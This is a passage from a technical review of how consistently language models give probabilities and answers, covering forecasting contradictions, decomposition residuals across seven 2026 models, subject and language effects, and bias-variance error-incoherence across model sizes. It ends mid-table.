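Each repair reduced violations of its own check, although violations of expected evidence fell only from 27% to 20%. Violations of other checks sometimes fell and sometimes rose. Repairing negation made the forecasts less accurate and more than tripled violations of the "and" check. This can happen if a model gives too low a probability to "P and Q will not both happen". The repair then raises the forecast for "P and Q", possibly above the forecast for P alone.

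Fluri and colleagues had already tried a simpler fix, instructing GPT-4 to write out the opposite question before answering. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and Bayes violations from 58.8% to 68.6%. When word choice was more random, the instruction lowered both paraphrase and Bayes violations, so it had no dependable effect on either.

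Training can also make a model more consistent on some checks and less consistent on others. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, before and after training it to forecast. On the arbitrage metric, violations fell by 15% overall, by 75% on the "and" check and by 67% on the consequence check, but they rose on the negation check.

### What remains in GPT-5.1

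Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested a much stronger forecaster, GPT-5.1 with web search. They used 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a test that regularly adds questions about future events, and had another model write related questions for each. The related questions included negations and "partitions", sets of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, so their probabilities should sum to one. They also included "ladders", in which each event implies the next, as winning by at least 5% implies winning by at least 1%.

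Of the original questions, 243 came from prediction markets and 1,344 from datasets such as economic statistics and share prices. In the table, a typical miss is the square root of the average squared miss.

| Measure | Market questions | Dataset questions |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.145 | 0.158 |
| Typical miss from a sum of one, negation | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Typical miss from a sum of one, partition | 0.35 | 0.57 |
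| Average amount by which neighbouring ladder forecasts are in the wrong order | 0.020 | 0.017 |

GPT-5.1 was about equally accurate on market and dataset questions, but its contradictions were distributed differently. Negation misses were about twice as large on market questions, while partition misses were larger on dataset questions, so neither source was more inconsistent in general. The inconsistencies clustered by the combination of subject matter and inference, a pattern that a single consistency score for each source would have hidden.

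The two kinds of contradiction also differ in how random they are. Yuan and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 ten times on every question and averaged the forecasts, which reduced the average squared miss by 76% for negation but only 21% for partitions. Averaging ten independent runs should remove nine tenths of the random part, so noise between runs would account for about 85% of the squared miss for negation and about 24% for partitions. Some of the rest may be noise from question wording, which did not vary between runs.

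Noise depends on the rest of the forecasting system as well as the model. The negation figures imply that a single GPT-5.1 forecast typically varied by about 0.14 between runs. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), a more structured system using GPT-5.4 had an average standard deviation of 0.041 across five runs on 50 market questions.

### Consistency without much accuracy

Yuan and colleagues also measured accuracy on the negated questions, so we can calculate how much error the negation check could expose. The Brier score was 0.152 for the original questions and 0.176 for their negations, an average of 0.164. Averaging the two forecasts for each event would remove every contradiction between them. Algebraically, this lowers the average Brier score by a quarter of the mean squared gap, or 0.047/4 ≈ 0.012.

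The contradictions therefore account for about 7% of the squared error. The other 93% would remain even if the forecasts agreed perfectly. Some of it comes from the unpredictability of events and some from misjudgement that both forecasts share (the repetition pattern), but the Brier score does not distinguish the two. The averaged forecast would score 0.152, no better than the original forecast alone.

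Actual repairs gave similar results. Moving each group of forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed all the violations but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. When the researchers gave GPT-5.1 the related questions together, along with its first forecasts and the rules, it satisfied every rule but its Brier score got 4% worse. GPT-5.1 can evidently apply the rules when it has the questions together, but it contradicts itself when it answers them separately.

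*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gave models invented protein classes and test results, along with the probabilities needed to apply Bayes' rule. Models without step-by-step reasoning broke the rule, but modern reasoning models calculated the correct probabilities exactly. Unlike the 2023 forecasting test, this one supplied the numbers, so it did not require models to keep their own separate estimates consistent.

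Yuan and colleagues achieved a larger gain by training a second model to revise each forecast after reading a group of related questions, along with their forecasts and the reasoning behind them. This reduced violations by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. But the accuracy gain did not come from removing contradictions. Without the training penalty for inconsistency, the Brier score improved just as much (9.7%), although far more violations remained. A version given ten attempts at one question, and no related questions, improved the Brier score by 8.9%. Without the written reasoning, violations still fell by about 80% or more, but accuracy improved by only 2.7%.

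### Topics and time horizons

Accuracy varies greatly by topic. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tested six models without web search and found that event category explained more of the variation in Brier scores than model capacity did. Some categories are less predictable for everyone, so low accuracy in a category does not by itself reveal a blind spot. The scores also do not show where contradictions fall, since GPT-5.1's contradictions did not follow its accuracy.

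Paleka and colleagues wrote 900 questions about distant events, resolving by the start of 2028, and built 300 sets of related questions for each check. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, violated the conditional check in 66% of sets, the negation check in 49% and the consequence check in 7%. They tested no other model on these questions and did not give GPT-4o a matching set about nearer events, so the effect of the time horizon is unknown. Once the questions resolve, researchers can compare the contradictions recorded in 2024 with what happened.

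## Probability judgements of frontier models in 2026

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) avoids the unpredictability of real events by using invented situations whose correct probabilities can be calculated exactly. This makes it possible to compare a model's contradictions with its errors question by question, a comparison the forecasting studies did not make.

The experiment tests an assumption behind Scientist AI, a proposed system that would make predictions without pursuing goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, whose training would penalise inconsistent probabilities. Potash asked whether current models are already consistent without this training.

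### One probability by two routes

One of the questions concerns an invented textile plant that may close by the end of the year. Three news sources have published conflicting reports about it. Each source is either careful or careless, and the model must judge which from the source's past reports. The correct probability that one of them, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful is 25.8%. If it is careful, the plant has an 11.4% chance of closing, and if it is careless, 37.4%. The overall chance is the average of those two figures, weighted by the probability of each case:

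0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307

This is the law of total probability, the rule behind the "expected evidence" check on forecasts. In general, for an event X and a hidden fact with possible states z,

P(X) = sum over z of P(z) × P(X given z)

Potash asked each model the five questions in this example in separate calls, so the model could not see its other answers. When Filbry and colleagues asked related questions in separate conversations, models broke the rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios in almost every comparison. When they asked the questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

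The model's direct answer for P(X) should match its decomposition D, the value that its other answers imply. The residual r is the gap between them in log-odds:

r = logit P(X) − logit D, where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

If a model put the plant's chance of closing at 40% while its other answers implied 30.7%, the residual would be about 0.41 in log-odds. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The same gap in percentage points produces a larger residual near 0% or 100%, so going from 1% to 2% counts about as much as going from 33% to 50%.

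Potash used only questions whose correct probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, because near-certain answers can pass consistency checks trivially. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) tested the rule that a model should not be more confident about a two-step question than about its second step alone. Their main model's stated confidence was usually extreme and broke the rule on only 4.9% of questions. When they instead estimated its confidence from how often 16 attempts agreed, it broke the rule on 31%.

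### Separating noise from persistent inconsistency

Potash measured rewording noise by asking some of the questions in three wordings, which began "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". If the three residuals were +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1, for example, they would average zero and the gaps would be noise. Residuals of +0.5, +0.4 and +0.6 would mean that the conflict persists across wordings.

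Averaging three residuals does not remove all the noise. If σ² is the variance between wordings, the average still has a variance of σ²/3, so Potash subtracted that amount:

persistent residual = √(mean of r̄² − σ²/3)

Here r̄ is the average residual for one question over its three wordings, and the mean is taken over all questions. A model with unstable but consistent judgements would score about zero. Each wording got only one attempt, so "rewording noise" includes the randomness in a model's choice of words.

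The table gives the results for seven models. The first two columns are in percentage points and the rest in log-odds.

| Model | Average gap | Median gap | Average residual | Rewording noise | Persistent residual (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) |
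| Grok 4.7 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5 | 1.6 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are the most consistent, and the difference between them is not statistically significant. DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku show substantial persistent inconsistency, while GPT-6.1 Sol's is small but detectable. The intervals are wide because the seven models have only 95 answered items in common, and the persistent residuals come from only 57 of those.

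Gemini and GLM have the same average residual and similar noise, but GLM's persistent residual could be zero. Averaging over several wordings would probably make GLM more consistent but leave much of Gemini's inconsistency.

The first two columns also show that the gaps are uneven across questions. If every question's gap came from the same bell curve centred on zero, the average gap would be about 1.2 times the median. It is roughly four to seven times the median for the three most consistent models, and about twice the median for the other four. A small number of questions therefore accounts for much of the inconsistency, especially in the more consistent models. The remaining inconsistencies seem to cluster in those questions rather than shrink evenly across all of them, although part of this pattern may come from some plain calculations in the test that every model gets almost exactly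 right.

DeepSeek is the clearest case of a model that is almost exactly consistent on most questions and persistently inconsistent on a few. Some items involve two hidden facts, so there are 130 comparisons between a direct answer and a decomposition. DeepSeek's residual was at most 0.1 in 91 of them, the same number as for Opus, but it exceeded 0.5 in 16, compared with 4 for Opus.

A fixed correction would not remove these conflicts, because most of the persistent inconsistency varies in size and direction from question to question. Haiku's direct answers averaged 0.14 higher than its decompositions, and Gemini's averaged 0.11 lower, but these average differences explain little of the inconsistency.

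### Which questions produce the inconsistencies

Potash used four kinds of question. The first concerns the reliability of sources, as in the textile example. The second gives an engineer's inspection log and three possible faults. The third uses claims with several linked parts, adapted from the HoVer dataset with invented names so that models cannot answer from memory. One such claim is true only if a certain company has its headquarters in a certain building and publishes a certain author who writes about certain subjects. In the fourth, the model is given a table of counts and must judge what would happen if someone imposed a particular treatment.

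The first three kinds each come in two versions, one that states every probability needed and one that describes the probabilities in words such as "usually" or "most sources are careful". The table gives the average residual for each kind.

| Kind of question | GPT-6.1 Sol | Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek | Grok | Gemini | GLM | Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults, in numbers | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
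| Sources, in numbers | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Linked claims, in numbers | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Faults, in words | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Sources, in words | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Linked claims, in words | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Imposed treatments, in numbers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

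Residuals are near zero on the simpler calculations and largest on linked claims described in words, where they reach 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Vague language alone cannot explain this, because the fault questions in words also require models to turn "usually" into a number, and six of the seven models have residuals of 0.11 or less on them. Four models, including Gemini and Haiku, are less consistent on linked claims with every number given than on fault questions in words. DeepSeek's persistent residual is larger on questions in numbers (0.36) than on those in words (0.19), although the intervals overlap.

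Vagueness still adds to inconsistency when a question has several linked steps. GPT-6.1 Sol was almost perfectly consistent on linked claims in numbers, so nearly all of its remaining inconsistency is on questions in words. Its inconsistencies therefore cluster by kind of question, but this does not establish a blind spot. Linked claims in words were the worst category for all seven models, as we would expect if they are just the hardest, and Potash had no equally hard questions of another kind for comparison.

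Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, provide separate evidence that logical links between questions affect consistency. They asked for the probabilities of various stock price movements and measured inconsistency as the largest change any one answer would need to reach the nearest consistent set. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model released by OpenAI in 2025, this averaged 0.2 percentage points. They also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how tightly logic connected the answers. The more tightly connected sets were further from consistency, by 0.1 points for questions about two stocks and 0.2 points for questions about two days. 95% of the model's answers were identical on all five attempts, so random variation is not the main cause.

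Models can make isolated mistakes even on questions they usually handle well. In one of Potash's items, technicians had charged 300 batteries either slowly or fast, and had used slow charging more often for batteries from one production line. DeepSeek gave a 67.35% chance that a randomly chosen battery would keep most of its capacity if charged slowly. That is the success rate among the batteries that technicians had charged slowly, and it ignores the difference between production lines. DeepSeek's answers about each line were all correct and implied the right figure, 60.5%. GLM made the same kind of mistake on this item.

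Longer reasoning did not make the models more consistent. DeepSeek used 16,900 tokens (fragments of words) of reasoning per answer but was not more consistent than GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus, which used about 400 and 500. Because the models differ in many other ways, Potash also compared the three wordings of each question within a model. Answers to the wording that led to more reasoning were neither more nor less consistent. In chess, Leela's contradictions fell steadily as it searched more positions, but the chess researchers set the amount of search themselves, whereas Potash relied on natural variation in the length of reasoning.

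### Subject matter and the form of the question

Inconsistencies could also cluster by subject. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models for the chances of success and failure in 60 scenarios from six areas, including health, business and everyday life. For 14 of the models, the two chances added up to between 104% and 117% on average. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, they added up to less than 100%. When a scenario stated the probability, every model repeated it and the bias disappeared.

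Subject area explained only 3.7% of the variation in this bias, compared with 24.2% for the particular scenario and 35.3% for the model. This is evidence against clustering by broad subject, at least for this kind of inconsistency. The kind of inference seems to matter more. Five of the models rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone in at most 10% of cases, but their probabilities moved the wrong way as evidence accumulated in 27% to 47% of cases. Part of this difference may come from one check being stricter than the other.

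Li and colleagues found that the form of the question had a similar effect. Each item had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. When they asked about each label separately, the probabilities from the commercial model Jev summed to 1.14 on average instead of one, and to more than one on 159 of the 160 items. Unlike the conflicts in Potash's test, this inconsistency affects nearly every item and is mostly in one direction, so a general correction could remove part of it.

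Jev's negation contradictions occurred mainly where it was uncertain. For Qwen3.8-27B, the pattern depended on how the researchers obtained the probabilities. When they used the model's next-word probabilities, the gaps were larger on items that human annotators disagreed about (a correlation of 0.45), which suggests that ambiguity plays a part. When the model wrote out its probabilities instead, the average gap fell from 0.293 to 0.122. The gap exceeded 0.1 in 12% of pairs for these written answers, against 19% for Jev, but the average was about twice Jev's because the gaps above 0.1 were bigger.

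Stronger models are not always more consistent. Among the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, GPT-OSS-120B was the most consistent, ahead of newer and generally more capable models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. All ran at their default reasoning settings, which may not suit every model equally. Inconsistency varied about a hundredfold across the models, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

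### Whether larger gaps mean larger errors

Within every model that Potash tested, larger residuals went with larger errors in the direct answer. The rank correlation ranged from 0.40 for Haiku to 0.62 for GPT-6.1 Sol, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two always rise together. The table compares consistent answers (a residual of at most 0.1) with inconsistent ones (above 0.5). Errors are average distances from the correct probability, in log-odds.

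| Model | Consistent comparisons | Direct error | Inconsistent comparisons | Direct error | Decomposition error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91 | 0.24 | 4 | 0.65 | 1.19 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 91 | 0.29 | 16 | 0.75 | 1.09 |
| Grok 4.7 | 73 | 0.24 | 20 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63 | 0.41 | 25 | 1.68 | 1.25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 59 | 0.21 | 26 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
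| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 53 | 0.34 | 32 | 0.89 | 1.41 |

Direct errors were 2.2 to 4.8 times as large on inconsistent answers. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus, these comparisons use only two and four cases, respectively.

Part of the relationship is a mathematical necessity. By the triangle inequality, the distance between two estimates cannot exceed the sum of their distances from the truth:

|r| ≤ direct error + decomposition error

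If the residual is 0.5, at least one estimate is wrong by 0.25 or more, although the whole error could be in the decomposition.

Potash's averages allow a rough calculation of whether inconsistent answers are worse than this inequality requires. On Gemini's 25 inconsistent comparisons, the two errors add up to 2.93 on average. Gemini's total residual across all questions limits the average residual on these comparisons to about 1.40. That leaves at least about 1.53 of error that the two estimates share, or 0.77 each. On Gemini's consistent answers, the shared error is at most 0.42. Gemini's two estimates therefore share more error in the same direction when they are inconsistent, which the inequality does not require. The same calculation gives a smaller excess for Grok and GLM but is inconclusive for DeepSeek and Haiku.

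Differences between kinds of question probably explain some of the correlation too. Averaged over the models, the direct error was 0.09 on questions in numbers and 0.69 on questions in words, which also tend to have larger residuals. A tester could therefore find many of the errors without the residual, by distrusting answers to questions in words. Potash does not report how much the residual helps to find errors within each kind of question. A test on clinical questions found a contrary result within models, so the link between residuals and errors may not hold everywhere.

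Which estimate is more accurate depends on the model. On inconsistent questions, the decomposition was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) found a sharper contrast between Jev and Laya, an open model that also returns probabilities. On one set of user requests with 150 possible labels, each model either chose a label directly or combined its probabilities for broad categories and for the labels within them. Compared with choosing directly, combining probabilities lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3.

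The check also finds a smaller share of the total error in the more consistent models. Multiplying the number of inconsistent comparisons by their average direct error puts their share of all direct error at about 44% for Gemini and Haiku, but only about 5% for Opus and 3% for GPT-6.1 Sol. More than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's error is on answers with a residual of 0.1 or less. Some of this error may reflect a different reading of words such as "usually", because Potash calculated the correct answers from numbers the models never saw.

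## Factual questions across subjects and languages

Potash's questions included the information the models needed. To answer plain factual questions, a model must rely on what it learned in training, which may cover some subjects and languages much better than others. If thin coverage causes contradictions, they should be concentrated in the subjects and languages the model knows least.

### City locations, medicines and word meanings

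*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) compared graded belief stability across three subjects in 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Graded belief stability is how often a model still supports a statement when that statement appears alongside others the model does not reject. Typical statements were that Surat is in India, that pentobarbital treats insomnia and that "hoagy" means an Italian sandwich.

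They did not ask the models for answers. Instead, they trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to estimate whether the model treats a statement as true, false or neither. Statements about invented places and medicines served as examples of "neither". A statement P counts as a belief if "true" gets the highest probability. The researchers then gave the model sentences of the form "Given x, P", where x is any other statement that the probe does not class as false, and a second probe estimated the probability of P given x. The stability of P is

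γ(P) = the share of statements x for which Pr(P given x) > t

where t is the lowest probability of truth among the model's beliefs in that subject. A belief with a stability of 0.9 stays above the threshold alongside 90% of the other statements.

Most of these pairs are about unrelated things, such as the locations of two different cities, so x should rarely affect P. Low stability therefore indicates sensitivity to irrelevant context, which is related to contradiction but not the same as it. Low stability also differs from error, because a false belief can be perfectly stable.

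The 12 models' average stability had a median of 0.88 for city locations, compared with 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medical uses. City locations were the most stable subject for every model except Llama-3.2-3b, the smallest, which was most stable on word definitions. Dies and colleagues suggest that city locations are more clear-cut than word meanings and require less specialised knowledge than medicine.

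Even among city locations, most models had a long tail of much more fragile beliefs. The same statements also tended to be fragile across models, after adjusting for how strongly each model believed them. The difficulty baseline predicts this overlap, although the probes may also work poorly on some statements in every model. Neither the number of parameters nor the number of layers was consistently related to stability, so the study gives little reason to expect these tails to disappear in larger models. It included no model released after March 2025.

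The size of the gap between subjects depends on the method. Estimating Pr(P given x) differently pushed most scores towards 1 and brought the subjects closer together. However, city locations also did better on a separate check of whether the probabilities fit together. At most 0.21% of pairs were exactly consistent in any model and subject, but the typical adjustment needed to make a pair consistent was 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for medicine and 6.2 for word definitions.

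### Direct and step-by-step answers

Subjects also differ in how many facts a question combines. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, tested nine models on 1,433 questions, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The models answered each question directly and then through a fixed series of smaller questions (which countries were founders, what their capitals are, and which capital is furthest north). In one version the model received all the steps at once, and in the other it answered each step in a separate request. The direct and step-by-step answers should agree, because the original question is the same.

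The table gives the results for the six question sets, with the small Mistral 7B for comparison.

| Question set | Mistral 7B, direct answer wrong | Mistral 7B, disagreement (steps together) | GPT-5.1, direct answer wrong | GPT-5.1, disagreement (steps together) | GPT-5.1, disagreement (steps separate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | 59.1% | 59.4% | 13.8% | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| Bamboogle | 84.4% | 77.2% | 15.4% | 11.4% | 10.6% |
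| CRAG | 74.8% | 75.3% | 35.0% | 18.4% | 17.2% |
| FRAMES | 88.1% | 82.6% | 27.7% | 20.7% | 30.3% |
| HotpotQA | 75.9% | 73.7% | 26.3% | 21.5% | 23.7% |
| MuSiQue | 87.2% | 86.2% | 46.1% | 35.1% | 40.3% |

Accuracy and agreement both rise with scale, but unevenly. With the steps together, GPT-5.1's disagreement rate is about a ninth of Mistral's on Mintaka and two fifths on MuSiQue. Its remaining disagreements are therefore concentrated in some question sets, largely those where it makes the most errors. Some are probably random, because the researchers could not switch off the randomness in GPT-5.1's answers.

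CRAG does not fit this pattern, because GPT-5.1 made more errors there than on FRAMES or HotpotQA but its answers disagreed less often. On at least 16.6% of the CRAG questions, both routes gave the same wrong answer, since 35.0% of the direct answers were wrong and only 18.4% of the answer pairs disagreed. Only 40% of the model's errors on CRAG could be detected from disagreement. Ranking subjects by contradictions alone would therefore make CRAG look easier than it is.

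These questions have many possible wrong answers, unlike the yes/no pairs behind the violation formula, so two wrong answers can conflict. Both answers were wrong in 67% of the disagreements that Madhwal and colleagues analysed from the strongest models. Checks on open-ended questions can therefore detect some errors that a negation check would miss, but they often cannot supply the right answer.

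### Six languages

In *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering*, Campese and Lauriola asked 11 open models different wordings of the same factual questions in English, Italian, German, Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese. To measure coherence, they used a separate language model to score how similar in meaning a model's answers to the different wordings were. The table gives this score for three of the models, along with averages calculated from the published scores of all 11.

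| Model | English | Italian | German | Chinese | Japanese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi4 14B | 53.8 | 52.6 | 52.9 | 51.6 | 53.5 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 49.1 | 46.7 | 47.1 | 54.0 | 53.2 | 56.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 44.0 | 41.3 | 42.1 | 39.6 | 39.9 | 38.6 |
| Average of 11 models | 51.4 | 49.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 49.8 | 51.1 |

Coherence varies considerably by language within some models, but the language averages differ by only about two points. No language has low coherence in every model. Vietnamese, for example, is the most coherent language for Qwen3 4B and the least coherent for DeepSeek-R1 32B.

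Vietnamese presumably makes up less of the training text than English, German or Chinese, yet its average is second only to English, which is evidence against scarce training data as a general explanation. Campese and Lauriola suggest that the simple word forms of Vietnamese help Qwen3, but they note that other models do not show this advantage. They did not measure how much text each model had seen in each language, so scarcity could still matter for particular models.

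The ranking of languages also depends on how coherence is measured. For Qwen3 235B, Vietnamese has the highest similarity score. But when the researchers counted how many of nine rewordings the model answered correctly, Vietnamese was among its three least coherent languages, along with Italian and German. Similarity scores can miss contradictions, because two answers that differ only in a date can still score as similar.

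Larger and more accurate models tended to be more coherent, but across all languages coherence correlated only 0.42 with size and 0.39 with accuracy. With 11 models, correlations of this size could easily be due to chance. Qwen3's overall coherence rose from 43.1 at 4 billion parameters to 49.1 at 80 billion, then fell to 46.1 at 235 billion, even though the largest version was the most accurate.

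### Simple relations that still cause trouble

In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that even strong models were not perfectly consistent on simple questions, such as which of two events came first or how two relatives are connected. They asked 12 models to compare every pair in a list, then estimated what share of the answers would have to change to fit a single order.

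On three lists of 20 items to place in time, this share was between 1% and 9.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and between 4% and 15% for OpenAI's o4-mini, two leading reasoning models of early 2025. On the relative positions of US cities, it was about 1% or less for both. Several smaller models did far worse on the cities, with shares above 80% for east–west comparisons, partly because they mishandled negative longitudes. Small models can be stable when placing a city in its country but highly inconsistent when comparing the positions of two cities.

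In the family test, the models received ten facts about 11 people and had to work out the other relationships. DeepSeek-R1 got 9.8% wrong and o4-mini 2.0%. The facts determined every answer, so these are error rates, but some of the errors also contradicted each other. For example, DeepSeek-R1 called the same person one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother.

These results suggest that contradictions remain in easier subjects as well as hard ones, but they do not rule out an effect of difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 made no errors about the layout of an imaginary map when given coordinates. It got more than a quarter of the comparisons wrong when given each point's position relative to the previous one, which required it to combine many steps.

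### Tests of newer models

Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, gave four newer models 500 problems about family relationships, each in two versions. One version used ordinary words, and the other used invented words with definitions, such as "nuk" for "is a parent of". The models answered without written reasoning. Qwen3.8-Max was the most consistent, getting exactly one version right in 37 of the 500 pairs. Gemma 4 31B did so in 68 and Qwen3.8-27B in 228, though some of Qwen3.8-27B's failures were answers in a format the test did not accept.

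Pashby's counts imply that 23 of Qwen3.8-Max's 37 conflicts involved great-aunts and great-uncles, which made up only 66 of the 500 problems. These relations were no harder for the model in ordinary words, and it solved 64 of the 66 problems. With invented words, it solved only 43. This is close to a blind spot, although the combination of long relations and unfamiliar words may simply be hard. When Pashby allowed up to 512 tokens of reasoning, the accuracy gap between the ordinary and invented wordings shrank to at most 1.4 percentage points for every model.

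*Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 360 short narratives. For each narrative, models filled in a grid with the time relation between every two events, in both directions. If one event comes before another, the second must come after the first. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite broke this kind of rule in 21.3% of the pairs it answered in both directions. The rate varied by relation, from 15% when one event came before the other to 51% when one event started later than the other but ended at the same time.

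DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-Luna were about equally accurate, with 24.7% and 27.2% of their answers wrong, but DeepSeek broke the rule in 0.3% of pairs and GPT-6-Luna in 6.4%. DeepSeek's errors on before-and-after pairs were concentrated in cases where both the narrative and the list of events put the later event first. It was right about 74% of the time in those cases and at least 91% of the time otherwise. The check almost never detected these errors, because DeepSeek usually gave matching wrong answers in the two directions. Writing the whole grid in one response may have helped it match them.

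*Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on spatial relations by letting them explore photographs of real rooms and then answer linked questions in a single response. One check compared a model's estimates of two distances with its answer about which was shorter. The other asked where a third object would be for someone standing at one object and facing another, then repeated the question with those two objects swapped, which should reverse left and right.

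| Model | Distance conflicts | Viewpoint conflicts | Viewpoint conflicts when shown the ideal route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 15.1% | 3.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 18.4% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.9% | 36.7% | 26.4% |

The viewpoint figures come from at most 53 pairs of questions, so 1.9% is one conflict. Opus and Sol became much more consistent when Liu and colleagues showed them the views along the best route, which suggests that most of their conflicts came from missing or forgotten evidence. Opus had no distance conflicts while exploring, although it scored only 54 out of 100 for estimating distances.

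## Easy and hard exam questions across model sizes

Comparing models from different companies cannot show what capability alone does, because the models also differ in training data and methods. Models from one family that differ mainly in size allow a cleaner comparison. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave models from such families the same exam questions and measured how much each model's answers varied. They wanted to know whether powerful AI systems will fail by reliably pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. Their results also bear on whether the remaining variation in a model's answers shifts towards hard questions as models improve.

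### Bias and variance on one question

Suppose that the correct answer to a question with four options is A, and that a model picks A on 60% of its attempts and B on 40%. Write the correct answer as y = (1, 0, 0, 0) and the model's answer on one attempt as f, so that picking B is (0, 1, 0, 0). The average over many attempts is f̄ = (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0). The average squared distance between the model's answers and the correct one splits into two parts:

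average of ‖f − y‖² = ‖f̄ − y‖² + average of ‖f − f̄‖²

The term ‖f̄ − y‖² is the bias squared, which measures how far the average answer is from the correct one. Here it is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. The other term is the variance, which measures how far single attempts are from the average, and here it is 0.48. Error-incoherence is the variance as a share of the total:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance) = 0.48 / 0.80 = 60%

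When a model picks one option on each attempt, the total is twice the probability of a wrong answer (2 × 0.4), and the variance is the probability that two separate attempts give different answers (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Even a model that guesses at random among the four options has an error-incoherence of only 50%, because its average answer is far from the correct one.

Hägele and colleagues used a version of this split based on log probabilities for their main results. The squared version showed the same overall pattern.

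### Results for Qwen3

The main test of model size used Alibaba's Qwen3 family of open models, in sizes up to 32 billion parameters. The models answered 5,700 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam, 100 from each category. Each model answered every question 30 times, three times after each of ten different sets of sample questions. The variance therefore includes the effect of changing the sample questions as well as the randomness in the model's choice of words.

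Hägele and colleagues grouped the questions by how long Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering. Accuracy was lower on questions that led to longer reasoning, so they used reasoning length as a measure of difficulty. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the easy questions and tended to have higher error-incoherence on the hardest.

This happens because bias and variance shrink at different rates as models grow. If N is the number of parameters, bias squared falls roughly as N^(−a) and variance as N^(−b), so the ratio of variance to bias squared changes as N^(a−b). The value of a was similar in every group of questions, but b was much smaller on harder questions. On easy questions b was larger than a, so variance's share of the error fell as models grew, while in the hardest group b was smaller than a and the share rose.

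The rise in error-incoherence with model size on the hardest questions is much less certain than the fall on the easy ones. Qwen3 showed the rise again on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a slight rise in the hardest of five groups of questions and a fall in the other four. Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise on MMLU. Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between a model's intelligence and its error-incoherence "inconsistent".

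### A larger share of less variation

The share can rise without a model's answers varying more often. The table gives invented figures for a small and a large model. Bias squared falls by 60% from the small model to the large one in both groups of questions, as it would if its slope were the same in both groups.

| Questions | Model | Bias squared | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
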